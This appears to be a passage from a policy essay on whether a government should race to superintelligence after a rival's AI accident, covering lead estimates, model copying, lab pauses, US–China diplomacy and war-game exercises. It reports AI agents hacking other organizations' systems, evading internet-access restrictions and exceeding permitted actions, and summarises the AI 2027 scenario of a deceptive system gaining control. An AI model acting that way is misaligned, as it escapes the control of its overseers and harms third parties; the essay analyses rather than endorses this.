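The winner could also let the rival finish its system and limit the damage by using the winner's own AI, for instance to repair vulnerable software and develop vaccines. Fearon thinks laboratory accidents and biological weapons made by terrorists are a greater military danger from AGI than conquest. If he is right, arriving first is useful mainly because it gives the winner some time to prepare.

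The winner may have little time before a rival catches up. Fearon stresses that even a brilliant design has no effect until factories and organizations put it to use. An AI might design a vaccine in a day, but a country would still need months to test it, make it and persuade people to take it. A winner with a seven-month lead might barely finish before the rival's system arrived.

There could also be latecomers other than China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. The minister would therefore need defences that worked against any careless developer, and according to the paper, researchers don't yet know whether they can make AI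 help defenders more than attackers.

### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed models whose weights companies keep private by an average of four months. The two comparisons overlap because most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, but they cover different periods.

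China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure measures performance rather than time, and a small difference in test scores can take months to close, so it doesn't contradict the other estimates.

Release dates may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead because American companies often use their best models internally for some time before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and companies act against copying.

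If a side is four months ahead and pauses for three, its lead shrinks to one month, assuming its rival continues at the same speed. The table shows the remaining lead for other starting leads and for a pause of one year, the least time Amodei hoped to gain.

| Lead before the pause | After three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open-weight models since January 2026) | 1 month ahead | 8 months behind |
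| 7 months (Chinese models, average since 2023) | 4 months ahead | 5 months behind |
| 9 months (possible gap as controls tighten) | 6 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| 14 months (largest gap since 2023) | 11 months ahead | 2 months ahead |

The leader could slow down without stopping. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That should put them 13 months ahead, but the Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months by copying. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 3.25 months. American laboratories could then give half of their computing power to safety research and eventually lose 3.25 months, half of their remaining lead.

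A short lead could also be worth more near the end of the race. *Against racing to AGI* explains that some supporters of racing expect advanced AI to do much of the alignment research. If it made that research ten times as fast, a one-month lead would allow ten months' work. But researchers would have to trust the system whose safety they were trying to establish, and a rival one month behind would soon have similar help making its own AI more powerful.

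### What copying and theft do to the lead

Much of the copying is distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and uses its answers to train another (CNAS, 2026). Companies often do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, described the illicit kind to the Senate. According to Anthropic, three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. ChinaTalk mentions a later campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges.

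American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning and to block suspicious users. Based on early evidence, Anthropic says these measures have reduced the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them.

Copying from a model's answers can't remove the whole lead. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a competitor's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. During that time the leader would move further ahead.

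If a careful laboratory pauses after finishing a model, thieves have more time to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A rival that obtained them would not have to pause. It would have the laboratory's most powerful system but not necessarily its safety work, which might not even be complete. By racing, the careful laboratory would have given a careless rival a better AI than the rival could have built alone.

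Like Amodei, IFP recommends tighter chip controls and stronger measures against copying, so that the United States has more time to manage the risks of automated AI research.

### Whether leaders have used their leads for caution

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its rules on developing dangerous models. It had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new rules, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

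Anthropic's change to its rule on pausing follows Aschenbrenner's view that only a company with a lead can be cautious without falling behind. Anthropic can reasonably say that pausing alone in a close race would give the lead to a company that might be less careful. But whether a given model leads to a pause now depends on how close the nearest competitor is. If every company adopted this rule and the leading ones stayed close together, none of them would pause, however dangerous their models became.

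Two companies did pause some of their work later that year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

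OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

These decisions are evidence against the strongest claim about competition, that it leaves no room for caution. OpenAI gave up time even though Anthropic was close enough to benefit immediately. But both companies acted after their own models had broken into other organizations' systems, when carrying on would have been hard to defend to customers and regulators. The summer pauses were also short. Two weeks is about 7 percent of a seven-month lead over China, and a three-month pause would use up more than six times as much of it.

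OpenAI's earlier promise to its Superalignment team is a better test of planned caution, because no accident had forced the company to make it. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without having kept the promise. Miles Brundage thinks that a single company's decision can now change who is ahead within weeks or months. A company whose lead could disappear that quickly will find it difficult to reserve several months for safety research that may never produce a product.

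There is some evidence that a leading company will stop after a visible failure, but much less that it will stop when its model seems to work and only the safety researchers want more time. The minister would need the company to be cautious even then, since the most dangerous system might be the one that behaved well in every test.

### Making the rival faster

The rival's speed may depend on what the minister does. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of an AI race takes hold.

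Suppose the minister's companies would build superintelligence in 24 months and the rival's in 30. A crash programme cuts her side's time to 18 months. If the rival doesn't react, her lead doubles to 12 months. But if the rival starts its own crash programme and finishes in 22 months, her lead shrinks to four months. Her own side has then had to hurry, and the rival's careless system arrives eight months earlier.

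She could still gain on balance if the rival was already working as fast as it could. An official who believes this should say what the rival is short of. If it lacks chips, for instance, more money may not help it much, and her programme would provoke a smaller response than in the example.

### Making the rival attack

A rival might also try to stop the responsible actor from winning. Karl Mueller of RAND, who writes about preventive attacks in the same collection as Fearon, says AI would lead to war only if leaders became more willing to use force and deterrence failed. In Mueller's view, leaders' beliefs about a rival's progress matter more than its actual progress. So even if Fearon is right that AGI won't allow a disarming strike, a frightened government might still attack to prevent one.

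An attack could include missile strikes on data centres, cyberattacks or the assassination of researchers. Mueller, citing his RAND colleagues Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, mentions that the winner might also be the attacker, since a state that already had AGI might use force to keep others from getting it.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war will happen. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, so many officials probably regard it as science fiction. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over computing that looks harmless. But either might take that risk if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes the danger worse, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced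 chips and its status is already disputed.

Officials who don't take AI seriously are less likely to attack a rival's laboratories, but they are also less likely to prepare for a loss of control. A deadly accident could make both more likely. After the grid failure, the rival's generals better understand the damage software can do to a country, and they may be much more alarmed by the minister's crash programme than they would have been a year earlier.

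China might have no interest in attacking American laboratories. Mueller suggests its leaders could be content to follow closely, steal what they can and apply American discoveries better than the Americans do. In that case, destroying the laboratories would hurt China too. This would make war less likely, but the minister would be racing against a country that planned to use her results.

Mueller groups the ways of discouraging an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation and reassuring the other side. These methods can work against each other. If the minister hides her laboratories, an attack becomes harder, but the rival has more reason to suspect that she is close to winning. She could reassure the rival by letting inspectors in, though the inspections might also show it where to attack.

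### Sabotage instead of a race

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to stop a careless rival without overtaking it. They argued that states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would begin with spying and could escalate to secret tampering, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing data centres.

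If the minister believes that the rival is reckless, sabotage has an advantage over racing, because her laboratories wouldn't have to build anything dangerous and she wouldn't need to rely on them being safer than the rival's. But under the same arrangement, she would have to accept that the rival might sabotage a project of hers that it considered reckless.

The main criticism is that nobody would know when to attack. Unlike a missile launch, the training of a superintelligent system might look like any other large training run until it was nearly over. A government might therefore act too early and attack an ordinary industry, or act too late to achieve anything. Analysts also disagree about whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) is a reply by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney.

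Sabotage could also make accidents more likely. A spy who disabled part of a developer's monitoring to delay its work might let a dangerous system escape. Once two governments were secretly tampering with each other's AI, each would suspect an attack behind every malfunction. If the rival's leaders believed the minister's agents had caused the grid failure, they would have no reason to examine their own developers' mistakes.

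### What a supporter of racing would have to show

A supporter would have to show that the lead would be long enough when it was needed, after the rival had copied what it could and responded to the race. In the earlier example, the minister's crash programme leaves her four months ahead. If her researchers need three months to make the system safe, she has one month to get defences in place before the rival's system arrives. If they need five months, the rival's system arrives before hers is safe.

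She would also have to commit her side to using its lead to be careful. Such a promise is easy to make two years in advance. A law could require her laboratories to stop if a system failed certain tests, and give someone outside the race the power to enforce it. The law would have to cover the case where the lead is smaller than expected, because her officials would most want an exception then.

Finally, her advisers would have to explain how the winner would contain the rival without starting a war. If they are relying on a decisive advantage, they need to answer Fearon's point about nuclear retaliation. If they are relying on better defences, they should say which ones require superintelligence. Backup generators and manual controls would have saved many of the patients who died in the grid failure, and the minister can pay for those now, whichever side is ahead.

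## How governments and companies reacted in 2026, and in simulations

The arguments so far concern what a government should do after a rival's AI accident, and the second half of 2026 gives some evidence of what governments actually do. AI agents from several American companies broke into other organizations' systems, and officials and executives in Washington and Beijing had to respond. The minister would want to know whether they moved towards racing or restraint. She should also check what each of them wanted before July, because a politician who cites an accident to support an old policy hasn't changed course.

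### Washington after July

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already threatening Chinese developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). His hostility to Chinese models therefore predates the attacks he later blamed on them.

In an August column carried by Business Standard, Kenneth Rogoff used the Hugging Face incident to argue for cooperation. Companies usually warn that regulation would let China get ahead. Rogoff replied that China has repeatedly copied or stolen American breakthroughs. If it can keep doing so, he argued, racing will keep producing more dangerous systems without securing a lasting lead. He concluded that safety would eventually require international cooperation, as nuclear arms control did in the Cold War.

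By mid-September, Google had joined Anthropic and Meta in reporting that its agents had hacked other companies during safety tests. The heads of the largest American AI companies were calling for slower development of the most powerful models, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* was the most detailed of these appeals.

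The French developer Mistral and others accused their American competitors of using safety to protect their market dominance, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI giants need to hit the brakes first* (2026). Thorbecke writes that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely.

President Trump refused to slow AI development, saying in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His administration had already named its AI plan "Winning the Race", as 80,000 Hours points out.

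On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls. They set deadlines for it on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, an independent committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance. The companies also promised a process to stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways.

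That promise describes the July incidents so closely that the incidents probably influenced the accord. But the published milestones don't limit how fast a company works or how powerful its models become, so a company could meet all of them while training its next system faster than before.

A congressional investigation of Chinese models put more emphasis on competition. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report whose first recommendation was to "Build the American Alternative". The chairmen compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Removing such technology later takes years and costs taxpayers billions of dollars.

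The report's findings concern dependence on a foreign supplier, the copying of American models and security flaws that ordinary tests may miss. It calls for an American model that customers can download and run themselves, priced to compete with Chinese models. This is a race for ordinary customers, much like replacing the rival's grid software.

### Beijing and a rival's accident

For China, the July incidents were a rival's accidents, so Chinese reactions are a closer test of the argument for winning the race. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published a commentary on 19 September, after a newspaper reported that Google's Gemini had hacked into other companies during a test. The commentary compared AI development to a motor race in which the "reckless front-runner" keeps hitting the walls and should brake, while the rest of the world need not.

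The commentary called a "global timeout" unfair and unrealistic because the United States had already made enormous gains while most other countries were only beginning to catch up. It also accused American companies of preaching safety while lobbying to delay regulation and quietly dropping their promises to withhold dangerous models.

Xinhua thus accepted premise 1 (the rival's conduct caused the accident) and premise 2 (the rival will be as careless again). But it asked the careless side to slow down rather than concluding that China had to hurry. Such a slowdown could in practice help China as much as hurrying would. An American official could reasonably suspect that this was the purpose, although Xinhua wrote only that the front-runner should slow down "first", which left room for others to follow.

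Eric Xu suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up because he thought their systems might be too weak to encounter the risks. He did not argue that American recklessness made a Chinese victory urgent. According to Thorbecke, Xu also acknowledged a need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese developers took his advice.

The Chinese government took a more cautious line in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September in Chinese and English. The framework warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and raises the question of whether this could exceed human control. The first two versions also appeared in September, in 2024 and 2025, and version 2.0 had already made preventing a loss of control one of its principles, so version 3.0 was not necessarily a response to the summer's incidents.

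Later in the autumn, Chinese officials announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing the weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said that AI systems able to improve themselves would require international cooperation. Thorbecke attributes the new caution to debates abroad and in China. She adds that China's ruling party is so concerned with control that it has little reason to tolerate machines it can't control. If she is right, Beijing has a reason for restraint even if it doesn't trust Washington.

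### From a red phone to "joint guardrails"

The two governments had started discussing an emergency channel long before July. They held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, and a large American delegation went to Switzerland the following year with high hopes. The Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

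The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Mythos was an American success rather than an accident, and unlike Sputnik, it helped get the two rivals talking again.

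After the July incidents, the channel had a clearer purpose. Bessent and other American officials met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters on 20 September. They proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to LB.ua. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's continued public rejection of guardrails.

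Trump and Xi's summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House still announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The minister's grid failure would easily qualify. But Triolo stressed that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. In the grid example,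 the rival's government could not have warned anyone during the four days the software hid the power cuts.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. Thorbecke recalls that during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line, but Beijing declined the call. By 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

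In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that, beyond the telephone line, he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump sounded less cooperative at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where he told the other leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi, by contrast, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

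After returning to Washington, Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He explained that super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he objects to an international regulator but not to a bargain with Xi. He gave no details of the guardrails and no date for negotiating them.

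The only specific limit came from Bessent, who said the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military actions. China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Thorbecke calls the agreement the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation between the two powers.

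Supporters of the minister's first memorandum could cite this record to support premise 4, that no agreement will stop the rival in time. Three years of talks have produced a promise about nuclear weapons, a vaguer one about other military decisions and a plan to exchange warnings. None of these would slow a laboratory in either country. Her other advisers could answer that although the Chinese delegation wouldn't discuss runaway AI seriously in 2024, both presidents were publicly worried about controlling AI in 2026.

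### Refrigerators, outages and chips

Bessent, who helped negotiate the channel, came close to the argument for winning the race when he treated a rival's carelessness as a reason for an American lead. After Shenzhen, he said on CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today came from Chinese models, which he called dangerous. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead and supply the means of protection, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

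His factual claim was too broad, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. Even if he meant only deliberate attacks, Xinhua mentions a counterexample, in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude against OpenAI's defences.

A week earlier, Bessent had given a more specific example. He said the hackers who switched off refrigeration in French supermarkets in October had used a Chinese model without guardrails. He offered no public technical evidence, according to *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Three days before he spoke, French authorities had blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Both accusations could be true, since Iranian hackers can also download a Chinese model.

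If so, a Chinese company helped cause real damage abroad by releasing a model without protections. But the hackers wanted the food to spoil, so this was an attack, not an AI accident. A more advanced American model also probably would not have prevented it. China's Ministry of State Security said the hackers got in through remote management systems, and it recommended strong passwords and turning off unneeded remote access.

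A wave of outages in the United States in November disrupted travel, banking and even classified communications. Companies and agencies caused the outages while hurrying to repair software flaws that AI had found, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information linking the outages to one another or to a malign actor (Los Angeles Times, *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans*, 2026).

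With no foreign culprit, the public did not rally behind the president. Even loyal allies accused his administration of lying about the cause, and Democrats called it too deferential to technology companies. Trump replaced the national cyber director. A day later he announced joint guardrails, but no official connected the two, and he was also dealing with voters' opposition to data centres after his party lost the midterm elections.

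The administration's most consequential move that month was to tighten the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress had expected such rentals to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The election defeat and reports that Nvidia's chief executive had an affair with an alleged Chinese spy gave the rules momentum, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. No accident prompted them. China objected but did not immediately escalate, keeping its own export restrictions on critical minerals suspended.

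### Who used the accidents, and for what

In the table below, "racing" includes efforts to lengthen a lead by holding the rival back. Rules that make development safer without slowing it count as neither racing nor restraint.

| Reaction | Direction | Did an AI accident prompt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rogoff's column | Restraint | Yes |
| Amodei's call for a slower pace | Both: slower at home, tighter limits on China | Yes for the slower pace; his wish to limit China is older |
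| Trump's refusal to brake | Racing | No, an earlier view |
| White House accord | Neither | Probably |
| House report on Chinese models | Racing, in commercial products | No |
| Xinhua's commentary | Restraint, for the United States | Yes, though Beijing's suspicion of American limits is older |
| Eric Xu's remark | Racing, with a call for balance | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Neither | At most in part |
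| US–China incident channel | Neither | In part, but Mythos revived the talks first |
| Bessent's case for an American lead | Both, since he also negotiated with China | No, deliberate attacks and an earlier view |
| New American chip restrictions | Racing | No, an election and a scandal |
| "Joint guardrails" | Restraint, if anything comes of them | Unclear |

Xu is the only one in the table who treated an accident as a reason for his own side to speed up, and he did so because China was behind.

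The table doesn't show that accidents make people favour restraint. It may mostly record whose argument the news helped, since people who already want restraint have every reason to mention an American accident, and Americans who want to race gain nothing by mentioning it. Amodei is the best evidence of a real change, because in 2024 he wanted democracies to build quickly, and slowing down could cost his company money.

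### Why 2026 is a weak test

The minister's side is ahead and the accident happened to the rival, but no government was in that position in 2026. The United States was ahead, but the accidents came from its own companies. An American official who argued that a reckless rival must not win would have had to explain why American agents had done the hacking. China could point to a rival's accidents, but it was behind and could not easily promise to win the race.

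The harm was also small. Nobody is known to have died when the agents escaped, and most voters never had to decide whom to blame. A disaster that killed eleven thousand people could frighten leaders into an agreement they wouldn't consider after a break-in at a software company, or it could make talking to the rival politically impossible. The reactions of 2026 would probably have looked much the same whichever effect such a disaster would have.

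Public statements are an incomplete record, since a government can call for human control at a summit while secretly increasing its laboratories' budgets. The summits, the midterm elections and the Nvidia scandal all influenced policy during these months, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any accident.

### What players do in crisis games

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise about the future of AI. Teams play governments, including those of the United States and China, and leading AI companies. Each round, they decide what research to pursue and which policies to adopt, and facilitators work out the consequences. The technology advances from round to round, potentially until someone builds AI that transforms the world.

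*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri, describes what facilitators learned from 43 of these games, held over four years. Races tended to destabilize the simulated world. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. International agreements emerged repeatedly but were often fragile. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, because a team could lose its advantage if someone stole its research.

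Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game dramatically. This supports the idea that an accident can make leaders reconsider, but it doesn't establish what they will then decide. To learn that, facilitators would have to run the same game many times and vary only whose system caused the accident. The published lessons instead come from the experience of facilitators, who know the game's purpose and may be influenced by it.

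A simulation's rules also affect its results. If the designers make hasty development dangerous, teams that race will often do badly, and players will learn that coordinating works better. That is useful training for an official who has never considered the problem, but the official can't learn from it how dangerous haste really is. Players also don't have to face voters or explain to a parliament why they let the other side catch up.

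RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes an exercise based on a crisis closer to hers. Participants acted as the president's senior national security advisers during a wave of cyberattacks on infrastructure. They spent much of the discussion on who was responsible, because the attackers might be a foreign state or AI agents acting without anyone's orders. Retaliation makes sense if a hostile government is behind the attacks, but if the agents are out of control, that government's help may be necessary.

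The exercise suggests that the first hours after an accident could be too early for either of the minister's memoranda. Officials who don't yet know what they are facing will want investigators, repairs and a way to reach the other government. An incident channel is useful then even if it doesn't limit anyone's research, because a credible message that an attack was unintended could keep a government from retaliating.

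### The race branch of *AI 2027*

The best-known account of leaders who race after a warning is the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published it in April 2025 to describe in detail how superintelligence might arrive. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain is ahead of a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, which benefits from a model that Chinese spies have stolen.

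In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find inconclusive evidence that their most advanced system is misaligned and has deceived them. DeepCent is only about two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. In one branch of the story, the committee continues, with some quick repairs, because it fears a pause would hand the lead to China. The AI gains more and more influence and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, and researchers replace the system with one whose reasoning they can check.

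The story shows, step by step, how well-informed people with a small lead might come to ignore a warning. It can't show how likely that is, because the committee's decision is invented. The warning comes from the leader's own system, and China has not caused a disaster. The committee uses the rival only as a reason not to stop. That argument is simpler than the minister's, and any country with a competitor close behind could make it.

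OpenAI faced a much milder version of this decision when it paused part of its training in 2026. The company in the story would have had to give up the system that was doing most of its research.
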